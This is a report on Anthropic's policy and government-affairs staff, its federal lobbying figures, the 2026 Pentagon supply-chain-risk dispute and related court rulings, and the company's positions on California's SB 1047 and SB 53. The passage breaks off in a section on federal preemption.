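# Anthropic's policy and government affairs leadership, and the positions it has taken

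## Who has led Anthropic's policy work since its founding

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it makes the Claude family of AI models. Like other large technology companies, it has a policy office, whose staff work out the company's position on proposed laws and argue for it to legislators and officials. They also manage relations with foreign governments, which may be customers as well as regulators, and political risk, since one government order can suddenly close a market.

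Anthropic's Public Policy team does much of the company's policy work. Jack Clark, a co-founder, ran policy from the early days until March 2026, when Sarah Heck took over. That month Anthropic listed the team's subjects as model safety and transparency, protection for people who pay electricity bills, infrastructure investment, export controls and "democratic leadership in AI". In August 2026 the company created a more senior post, Chief Global Affairs Officer, and gave it to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge.

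### Clark, Heck and the search of 2025

Clark was a technology journalist before joining OpenAI, where he became policy director. He headed public policy at Anthropic for about five years. He also wrote about AI under his own name, and one of his essays set off a public quarrel with David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI.

By 2025 the company wanted someone else to run its day-to-day dealings with Washington. According to The Information, Anthropic had spent months looking for a head of government relations when, in June, it came close to hiring a Republican. That would have been a change from earlier in the year, when it hired several people from the Biden administration, the best known of whom is Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security. Two people familiar with the matter said those hires had annoyed the Trump officials who handle AI. After more internal discussion, Anthropic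 decided against the Republican and promoted Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration. Clark told The Information that a further recruit would report to Heck and serve as the main contact in Washington, but he would not give the person's name or party.

We can infer little about Anthropic's politics if it changed its mind because of doubts about one candidate, but a good deal if it was reluctant to put any Republican in charge. The company later courted Republicans in other ways. It hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm whose founder, Brian Ballard, has raised money for Trump, and added Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board. But a lobbying firm follows its client's instructions, and a director doesn't run the policy staff. Heck and Cuéllar, who have since taken the senior policy jobs, both worked under Obama.

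Heck became head of the Public Policy team in March 2026, having joined Anthropic as Head of External Affairs. She was previously Head of Entrepreneurship at Stripe, a payments company, and before that led policy on global entrepreneurship and public diplomacy at the White House National Security Council. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* reported that she would report to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. The company planned to triple the policy team and to open its first Washington office that spring. Heck told Axios that "the window to get policy right is closing" and that she was building a bipartisan team.

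Clark meanwhile became Head of Public Benefit and took charge of a new internal research body, the Anthropic Institute. It combined three existing groups: the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what AI systems can do; the Societal Impacts team, which studies how people use them; and the Economic Research team, which tracks their effects on jobs and the wider economy. The founding hires were Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, to work on AI and the rule of law; Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia; and Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI. The Institute was also starting work on forecasting AI progress.

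The reorganisation separated research from advocacy. Under the March plan, the Public Policy team works on issues where the company has settled positions, while the Institute studies open questions and publishes what it learns. The division is sensible, but both teams belong to a company with a large stake in the answers. Anthropic presents the Institute's access to information that only AI developers hold as its great advantage, but outsiders lack that access, which makes the Institute's findings hard for them to check.

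### Cuéllar and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

On 4 August 2026 Anthropic named Cuéllar, who goes by Tino, to lead its work on policy, international engagement and government relationships worldwide. He sat on the Supreme Court of California and before that directed Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. He worked in the White House and federal agencies under three presidents and served on the President's Intelligence Advisory Board. Until July 2026 he was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank with scholars in 20 countries. He also co-led the California working group whose 2025 study informed SB 53, an AI safety law that Anthropic endorsed.

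Like Heck, Cuéllar reports to Daniela Amodei, a spokesperson told Reuters. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026) also reports that his job is in San Francisco, not Washington. The spokesperson described him as a consensus builder, and he will need to find common ground with an administration that had, within the year, blacklisted the company's technology at the Pentagon and briefly barred foreigners from its best models. Oren Cass, founder of the conservative think tank American Compass, predicted that Cuéllar would be "open-minded" towards the administration's positions, though Cass is a friend of his and the comment is more a personal endorsement than a forecast.

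Neither the company's announcement nor Reuters mentions Heck. Policy is now one of Cuéllar's responsibilities, which suggests that Heck now reports to him instead of directly to Amodei, but neither account specifies this. The best evidence of who leads the Public Policy team in December 2026 is still the nine-month-old announcement of her appointment.

Cuéllar came to the job from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that selects members of Anthropic's board and advises the company on its public benefit mission. The trust has four members, according to Dastin. It is meant to give people without a financial stake a say in who governs the company, because investors want returns. Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026 and stepped down in August to take the executive post.

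Cuéllar went from overseeing Anthropic to working for it in only seven months. If a seat on the trust can lead to a senior job, trustees have a reason to stay on good terms with management, which weakens their independence. But Cuéllar gave up his seat, and the trust will choose his successor by its normal process, so hiring him doesn't give the company a vote on the trust. A former trustee may also be better placed than an outsider to judge whether the company's promises to governments are sound, though the trust still lost a quarter of its members to the company it oversees.

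### Sellitto and the work with foreign governments

Michael Sellitto had "global affairs" in his title at Anthropic before Cuéllar arrived. Sellitto began in the US State Department, where he worked in the Bureau of Counterterrorism and then as a special assistant to two deputy secretaries of state, William Burns and Antony Blinken. From 2015 to 2018, under Presidents Obama and Trump, he was Director for Cybersecurity Policy on the National Security Council staff. He led international engagement on cybersecurity and promoted a framework for strategic stability in cyberspace. He later became the first employee and founding deputy director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI).

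Michael Sellitto's title at Anthropic has changed twice. In December 2023 he was Head of Geopolitics and Security, according to SCAI's *Michael Sellitto* (2023), a participant's page for a Singapore government conference on AI. SCAI describes the job as mainly analysis of how AI would affect national competitiveness, international relations and international security. A profile from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank where he is an adjunct fellow, calls him Head of Global Affairs (CNAS's *Michael Sellitto*). By 2026 he was Head of International Policy, according to Milken Institute's *Michael Sellitto*, the kind of biography that speakers at the institute's events write themselves.

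"Global affairs" thus became a more senior role at Anthropic, with a broader scope. For Sellitto the term meant roughly the world outside the United States, while for Cuéllar it covers relations with every government, including the US government. The larger technology companies use the term in this broader sense, and OpenAI had already given its policy chief, Chris Lehane, the title of Chief Global Affairs Officer. "International policy" describes Sellitto's remaining work more exactly. It is unclear whether his title changed to make room for the new post or had already changed.

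There is little documentation of Sellitto's work abroad for Anthropic. He took part in the Singapore conference and sits on the board of the Frontier Model Forum, through which the leading AI developers work together on safety. He may have done more than the record shows, because American law requires companies to report their lobbying of federal officials but not their meetings with ministers in other countries.

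A third person joined this work in the summer of 2026. Law360's *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel* reported that the company's previous general counsel was moving to a role coordinating with international governments. Anthropic then had a chief with a worldwide remit, a head of international policy and its former general counsel all dealing with foreign governments.

### What the lobbying disclosures show

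Dealings with Washington are much better documented. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company with its own lobbyists must report its federal lobbying spending every quarter, to the nearest $10,000. It must also list the subjects it lobbied on, the government bodies it contacted and the lobbyists who contacted them. Legilist, a website that republishes these filings, lists Anthropic's spending from the start of 2024 to March 2026. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, gives the figure for the following quarter.

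| Year | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $100,000 | $150,000 | $220,000 | $250,000 |
| 2025 | $360,000 | $920,000 | $1,010,000 | $840,000 |
| 2026 | $1,560,000 | $1,970,000 | | |

The company spent $720,000 in 2024 and $3.13 million in 2025, and it passed the 2025 total in the first six months of 2026. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 spending rose to 4.3 times its earlier level. (Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives the increase as 344 per cent; on the unrounded sum it is 333 per cent.)

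Axios connects the surge with the company's fight with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. The filings partly support this, since their subjects for early 2026 include defence procurement, supply-chain risk and "acceptable use policy". But the steepest jump in the table came between the first and second quarters of 2025, when spending went up two and a half times. Congress was then debating a ban on state AI laws, and the Pentagon dispute had not begun. It looks as if the company was building a permanent operation and the crises of 2026 sped this up.

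The closest available figure for Anthropic's lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026 is a combined total. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the Project On Government Oversight, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23 per cent more than in the second quarter. If Anthropic's spending grew at the same rate, it spent roughly $2.4 million. That is only a guess, because Nvidia made up nearly half of the second-quarter total and could account for the whole increase.

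Some published totals for earlier years are too high. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* says that Anthropic spent just over $5.1 million on lobbying from 2023 through the end of 2025, but the company's own reports for 2024 and 2025 total $3.85 million. The difference, about $1.25 million, is very close to what the newspaper says Anthropic has paid outside lobbying firms. A company's own report is already supposed to include those fees, so the higher total probably counts most of them twice.

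These sums are middling for the industry. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent $5.99 million, Google $3.57 million, Microsoft $2.69 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta was still the biggest spender among the large technology companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million. Anthropic has a much smaller presence in Washington than Meta or Google, but it outspent OpenAI, its closest rival, in both 2026 quarters for which the two can be compared.

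The range of subjects Anthropic lobbies on has grown along with its spending. Its report for January to March 2026 had three subject headings: computing, science and defence. The next one, *Lobbying Report* (2026), added health care, consumer safety, energy and labour. It also added the Commerce and Treasury departments to the list of bodies contacted, which already included Congress and the White House. The forms list the bills a company discussed but don't record whether it supported or opposed them, which seriously limits their value as evidence.

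Anthony Cimino signed the second-quarter report. He worked for the House Financial Services Committee from 2007 to 2012 and was first listed as an Anthropic lobbyist in early 2026. Two people from Democratic offices joined the list at the same time. Benjamin Merkel spent more than a decade with Senator Patty Murray and then became the Biden White House's liaison to the Senate. Justin Maturo worked for several House Democrats and, in 2024, at the Defense Department.

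The other four in-house lobbyists were there before them. Mary Croghan worked in the first Trump White House and for Republicans on the judiciary committee. Jared Powell was chief of staff to Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican congresswoman, and Leah Graham served in George W. Bush's White House and Commerce Department. Brian Peters started out working for Jay Inslee, then a Democratic congressman. Excluding Cimino, whose committee post doesn't reveal a party, three of the lobbyists have Republican backgrounds and three have Democratic ones. Rachel Appleton, who came from the Biden Justice Department and was the company's first in-house lobbyist, is on neither of the 2026 lists.

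Anthropic's outside lobbying firms also come from both parties. The Washington Examiner reports that since 2023 Anthropic has paid nearly $1 million to Acquia Group and Continental Strategy, both founded by Republican lobbyists, and about $250,000 to Tower 19, which is aligned with Democrats. Fierce Government Relations and Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid signed on in late 2025, and Avenue Solutions, a Democratic firm, registered in 2026. On these figures, Republican firms were earning the larger share well before the break with the Pentagon, which is evidence against the view that the company dealt only with Democrats. The Democrats held the senior staff jobs, where officials would notice them.

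### Campaign money and the 2028 candidates

In April 2026 Anthropic set up a political action committee, AnthroPAC, to give money to congressional candidates of both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily and can each give up to the legal limit of $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

That October the company advertised for someone to lead a "presidential engagement program" for the 2028 election. The new hire would map the likely candidates in both parties, offer them and their advisers teaching on AI policy "on equal terms", prepare Anthropic's executives for those meetings, and plan for the party conventions and the presidential transition, according to the job description reported in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026).

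Companies have always cultivated presidential campaigns, usually through their government affairs staff. Bruce Freed, president of the non-partisan Center for Political Accountability, told Forlini that he had not seen it done so formally and that he thought the aim was "shaping or staving off government regulation or oversight". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, complained more broadly about the industry, telling POGO that all the money is on the side of no regulation.

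Steinhauser's charge doesn't fit Anthropic well, since the company has asked for some regulation and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower AI development to give safeguards time to catch up. Freed's suspicion is harder to dismiss, because a company that wants rules still has an interest in which rules it gets. Critics can also point to the design of the job, because the team that offers candidates an even-handed education in AI policy will also run the company's political funding.

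## The national security hires, the 2025 advisory council and the Pentagon dispute

At Anthropic, Tarun Chhabra works on national security, the subject over which the company and the Trump administration have fought hardest. He served on Biden's National Security Council from 2021 to 2025, most recently as deputy assistant to the president and coordinator for technology and national security. According to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*, he led the development of US policy on export controls, investment controls and data security, and ran diplomacy on these subjects with allies and partners such as Japan, South Korea and India. Earlier he wrote speeches for a defence secretary and was a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

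Anthropic hired him soon after he left government. The exact date isn't public, but he was there by 30 May 2025, little more than four months after Biden left office. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that day that White House officials were complaining about the hire.

### What the national security policy team does

Chhabra is Anthropic's head of national security policy. The company's job postings are the best guide to what that involves, though they describe what Anthropic wanted from recruits, not what its staff have since done. According to the job posting *Chief of Staff, National Security Policy*, the head concentrates on outside engagements, strategy and final decisions, while the chief of staff manages the team day to day, drafts papers for the head and stands in at internal meetings.

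The team argues for policies to governments and helps write Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic's *National Security Policy Lead* (2026) describes a role designing policy proposals, shaping the company's approach to national security risks from its products, and supporting the use of AI by US and allied defence and intelligence agencies. Candidates needed a current or recent top-secret clearance and ideally ten years' experience, and the salary was $295,000 to $345,000. The posting is dated 2 March 2026, the day before the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's *National Security Policy Lead, Cyber* describes a second post, the company's main representative on cybersecurity to Congress, federal agencies and allied governments.

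Two other Biden officials arrived around the same time as Chhabra, but neither took a national security post. Elizabeth Kelly, who had directed the government's AI Safety Institute, became Head of Beneficial Deployments in March 2025, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden staffers find powerful new home to keep up fight against Trump*. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, became an outside adviser to Anthropic.

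### The staff who sell to government

A separate public sector group sells Claude to government agencies. Thiyagu Ramasamy headed it in July 2025, when the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for national security. Joel Meyer, a former Homeland Security official who set up the department's first AI task force, is Head of Federal Civilian and runs sales to civilian federal agencies. He is also on the advisory board of Georgetown's CSET, which publishes his biography, *Joel Meyer*.

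In July 2026 Anthropic made Teresa Carlson its global head of public sector. She had led the worldwide government business of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm, and later founded the General Catalyst Institute, which brings together start-ups, venture capital firms and government leaders to shape policy. GovConWire's *Teresa Carlson Joins Anthropic as Global Head of Public Sector* describes her new job as leading work with government customers and partners.

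Chhabra's team formally deals with officials as policymakers and Carlson's deals with them as buyers, but the two teams' work must overlap. The cyber posting lists the "public sector go-to-market team" among the recruit's close partners, and a policy team that encourages armed forces to adopt AI helps create customers for it. The teams' interests diverge when a safety rule loses the company a sale, as happened in February 2026.

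### The Advisory Council

Anthropic announced its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council on 27 August 2025, a month after the Pentagon agreement. Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* lists the eleven founding members and describes their careers.

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Senate | Roy Blunt, Republican, who sat on the intelligence committee; Jon Tester, Democrat, who chaired the subcommittee on defence spending |
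| Advisers to leaders in Congress | Josh Hodges, who worked for Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican; Mike Kuiken, who worked for Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat |
| Defence and intelligence | Patrick Shanahan, acting defence secretary under Trump; David Cohen, deputy director of the CIA; Dave Luber, director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency |
| Nuclear weapons | Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby, who ran the National Nuclear Security Administration under Trump and Biden respectively |
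| Law | Christopher Fonzone, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel |
| Foreign policy | Richard Fontaine, chief executive of the Center for a New American Security and a former adviser to Senator John McCain |

Five council members come from Republican politics or administrations and five from Democratic ones, while Luber was a career civil servant. The council only advises, however, and the senior policy staff are much less balanced by party.

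The council's stated tasks are to help find and develop valuable uses of AI in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis, to deepen partnerships with government, and to support industry standards for responsible use. Much of this is business development. *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*, in Tom's Hardware, describes the council as a way of "locking in its place" in a rich market, and the timing fits. The article also suggests that Anthropic wanted help securing chips. That is less convincing, since it also says the company gets its computing power from Amazon and Google.

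Anthropic gave no details of the council's powers, its members' pay or how often it would meet. Pay matters because several members have other public or commercial roles. Shanahan was on the board of Leidos, a defence contractor, when he joined. Hodges and Kuiken were members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. The commission has also called Chhabra as a witness, according to its biography of him, *Tarun Chhabra*. People judging his testimony would want to know whether his employer was paying two of the commissioners, although there is nothing improper about a witness knowing them.

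Fontaine's position is the most awkward because he was already a member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had appointed him for his national security experience. Anthropic says that trustees have no financial stake in the company, and their independence depends largely on that. On the council, Fontaine also helps the company develop its government work. This is a modest overlap of duties unless Anthropic pays council members, in which case one of its overseers has been receiving money from the company.

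Reuters reported at the launch that Anthropic planned to expand the council. There is no public record of new members or of anything the council has done.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security customers, but it still barred them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that may kill without human oversight, and for "mass surveillance of Americans". In its complaint against the government, excerpted in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, the company argued that Claude could not do either "safely or reliably" and that the Pentagon had previously agreed to both limits. The reliability argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance, because a model might be very good at searching people's records, and the objection would then be to the surveillance itself.

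In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Officials argued that a private company can't dictate how the government uses technology in war, and that all the government's uses would be lawful, according to OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026). They denied that the dispute was about killer robots or spying on Americans.

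The Pentagon has a serious argument. Voters and courts can hold a government to account for what its military does, but they cannot hold Anthropic to account in the same way, and commanders need to know that their software will work when they need it. However, the two limits only made a difference for uses that the law did not already forbid. Anthropic was therefore asking for stricter limits than Congress had set, and the Pentagon was insisting on its right to do things that it said were not the issue.

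### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that he brought his deputy and several under secretaries, and told Amodei that no company could object to individual uses. He also raised a claim that Anthropic had questioned Palantir, a defence contractor that used Claude, about its part in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei denied it, but press reports that Anthropic later submitted to a court said the company had raised concerns with Palantir, which casts some doubt on his denial.

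Anthropic refused the terms on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth declared on social media that no military contractor could do any business with the company. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that a government lawyer later conceded in court that Hegseth's post had no legal effect.

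The formal designation was narrower. Hegseth signed it on 3 March, Anthropic received it on 4 March, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Claude within 180 days. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so contractors could still use Claude for their other business.

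### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. A federal court in California heard the challenge to the designation made under an older defence procurement law. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines the risk more broadly.

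Anthropic won its case in California, where Judge Rita Lin blocked most of the government's measures in March and set the designation aside on 27 August. In the *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026), she found that officials had wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising the government. She noted that, days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act on Anthropic, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. The Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic soon after calling it a danger.

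The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its functions to the government, and the majority held that manipulation doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic had argued that it has no "back door" or remote off switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions for ever.

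In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive because it appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that, on the majority's reading, whoever replaces Anthropic must also accept the defence secretary's terms or risk the same label. Her reading seems to me to fit the ordinary meaning of the word better, since a supplier that announces what its product may not be used for is negotiating terms rather than tampering with the product.

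The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. This is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding, though the two courts were reviewing different decisions under different laws.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). At the start of December 2026, the designation under the 2018 law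 therefore remains in force, while the other does not. The Pentagon says it has already stopped using Anthropic's products.

### What the policy staff did

Sarah Heck's role is the clearest in the record. She attended the meeting on 24 February and later gave the California court a sworn statement. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic court filing reveals Pentagon said both sides were "very close"* (2026), she said that the Pentagon never claimed during negotiations that Anthropic wanted to approve military operations, and that this claim first appeared in court papers. That may be true of a formal right of approval, but Hegseth's remark about objecting to individual uses, at a meeting she attended, comes close to the same complaint.

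Anthropic also disclosed in its filings an email of 4 March in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote much of the case for the designation, told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on the disputed uses. The email is embarrassing for the Pentagon but not conclusive, because an official could expect Anthropic to sign and still consider it a risk until it did. Ramasamy, from the sales side, gave a second statement disputing that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation.

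In April, after handing over the policy team, Jack Clark told a conference in Washington that Anthropic was briefing the administration on Mythos, its newest model, according to The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump's MAGA stooge slithers into controversial new job*.

There is no public record of what Chhabra did in the dispute, although he works on defence and outside engagement is central to his job. There is also no public record of what the council members did, including Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon. They may have helped privately, but Anthropic's most important defence partnership collapsed six months after it recruited eleven advisers to strengthen its partnerships with government.

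### Expertise or a Democratic cast

Anthropic was taking on classified work and needed people with clearances who understood how Washington makes decisions about chips, intelligence and AI. In early 2025, most officials with recent senior experience in those subjects had just left the Biden administration, so a company that ignored party would still have hired many Democrats. This explains Chhabra's appointment better than it explains the decision to promote Heck after almost hiring a Republican.

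Trump's officials saw Anthropic's hiring of former Biden staff, including Kelly and Chhabra, as a political choice, and Albergotti reports that they complained about it at a White House meeting. They were also angry about Anthropic's lobbying on state AI laws, Buchanan's opposition to a technology deal with Gulf states, and Amodei's predictions of job losses. This makes it hard to separate their dislike of the staff from their dislike of the company's positions. Albergotti cites Mary Croghan and Benjamin Merkel as policy staff who had worked for Republicans, but Merkel had spent his Senate career with a Democrat.

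Anthropic appears to have answered the complaint in October 2025, when Amodei cited the hiring of senior former Trump officials as evidence of good faith, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025). Three council members had served in Trump's first administration, though none of them ran policy.

The timing suggests that the hires did not cause the designation. The Pentagon signed its $200 million agreement in July 2025, about two months after the White House complaints, when Chhabra was already at Anthropic. Hegseth's new contract language came six months later, and Anthropic's refusal to accept it is the more direct cause of the break. Staff whom the administration trusted might have gotten Anthropic more than three days to negotiate, but no one has produced evidence that they would have changed Hegseth's mind.

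The Democratic leaning of Anthropic's team did not shut the company out of talks with the administration for long either. On 17 April, with the Pentagon case still in court and Heck and Chhabra still in their posts, Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reports that both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from the company's dealings with the rest of the government. The administration had a practical reason to talk, since Anthropic was building tools that mattered to the whole federal government.

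## Anthropic's positions on state AI laws, from SB 1047 to federal preemption

Congress has never passed a general law on AI safety, so American rules for AI developers have come from the states, especially California, where Anthropic and several of its largest rivals are based. Anthropic has usually wanted more regulation than other developers and less than safety campaigners. This pattern began with SB 1047, which Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024.

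### SB 1047

The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It required their developers to write a safety and security protocol, a plan for testing the model and controlling its risks. The tests had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. TelecomLive's *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs* reported that developers also needed a way to turn a model off. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance, and the state could sue for large penalties even if no harm had occurred.

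Anthropic (2024) set out its terms for supporting SB 1047 in a "support if amended" letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July. Hank Dempsey, its state and local policy lead, signed the letter, though Amodei later said he had written most of it. Anthropic did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to if the legislature made all the changes in the letter. It said it might or might not support a bill with only some of them.

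Anthropic's main objection to SB 1047 was that the state would decide in advance what a good safety plan contains. The company's own plan was less than a year old, and it had found many ambiguities when it first applied the plan to a product. Anthropic proposed requiring developers to publish a plan and be honest about it, but letting them choose its contents. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that AI developers, unlike laptop makers, can train their products to refuse to help a terrorist.

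| Provision | What Anthropic wanted in July | The bill in August |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement before any harm | Only for lacking, hiding or ignoring a plan, for lying about it, or for an imminent catastrophe | Much narrower, but the attorney general could still seek court orders to enforce the whole bill |
| Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | Abolished, with some powers moved to another agency, which could set binding requirements for auditors |
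| Liability | Make the quality of the plan a factor in judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Adopted in substance |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Delete them | Not addressed |
| Whistleblowers | Protect only employees, and only for reports about the safety plan | Not addressed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days instead of 72 hours | Not addressed |

Anthropic also asked the legislature to drop a section on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models, remove criminal penalties, and relax a requirement that outsiders be able to reproduce tests exactly. It wanted to fix wording that might have blocked outside testing, and to exclude authorised US military and intelligence operations from the definition of harm. Under its proposals, developers would publish a redacted plan and keep a copy for five years instead of filing it with the state. A company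 that modified someone else's model would take on the bill's duties only if it spent at least $10 million or a tenth of the original cost, whichever was greater. A court could order a developer to block access to a dangerous model, but not to delete it.

The committee amended the bill in mid-August. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom, in a letter signed by Amodei, that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed. The company now believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this". It still worried about the attorney general's powers and how the new audit rules would work.

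When Jack Clark posted the letter online, he said it wasn't an endorsement. In a December 2026 post, Amodei called it cautious support and said he had phoned the governor to repeat it. The post appears in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). Clark's description fits the letter better, since Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill, but the phone call may have expressed stronger support than the letter did.

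### The two criticisms and the veto

Safety campaigners thought Anthropic had weakened an already modest bill. On 7 August, before the amendments, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and noted that developers would not need a licence. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) reported that the amended version gave the state less power over AI companies. Wiener defended the changes he had accepted as "very reasonable".

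Amodei answers in the December post that the original bill would almost certainly have been vetoed unless at least one large AI company was at least neutral, and that all of them hated it. He doesn't count Anthropic as large at that time. He spent weeks rereading the text, sounding out other companies and drafting alternatives, and he thinks the industry nearly softened its opposition. He also blames campaigners for pushing too strong a bill in too partisan a way, which he believes helped build the anti-regulation coalition of the next two years.

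The other criticism was that Anthropic was helping to pass a harmful law. Meta said the bill would make California a bad place to develop AI, and OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead, according to ThePrint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote that "substantial problems" remained after the amendments. Anthropic replied that companies like itself could manage the burden, that smaller ones were largely exempt, and that Congress would probably not act before the dangers arrived, perhaps within one to three years.

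Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether a model was used in a risky setting. He thought it could give the public a false sense of security.

### What changed with SB 53

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group co-led by Cuéllar, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its report. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025. The company said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". Newsom signed the bill three weeks later.

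SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. These reports are normally due within 15 days, the period Anthropic had asked for in 2024. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation.

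SB 53 covers roughly the first half of Anthropic's 2024 proposal, publishing a plan and being honest about it, but omits the second half, liability for catastrophes. In his letter to Newsom, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had listed stronger incentives as essential, because with transparency alone a company could publish a very weak plan and face only public disapproval. His argument supports critics who say that Anthropic settled for a weak law in SB 53.

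Amodei now says that Anthropic had drafted a stronger version of SB 53, and that the bill's authors had to compromise to make at least one other large AI company neutral. Newsom's decisions support this account. He signed SB 53 even though it singles out the largest developers, as SB 1047 did, which suggests that industry opposition mattered more in 2024 than his stated objection. Amodei also says that SB 53 was only a start, and that it helped Anthropic promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and a law in Illinois that he calls the strongest in the country.

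### Federal preemption and the ten-year moratorium

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also reserve a whole subject for itself. For example, California might give developers 15 days to report a dangerous incident, and Congress might then pass a law allowing 30. California could keep its stricter deadline if the federal rule were a floor, but 30 days would apply everywhere if it were a ceiling. Congress could also forbid states to regulate the matter and set no deadline of its own, in which case developers wouldn't have to report at all.

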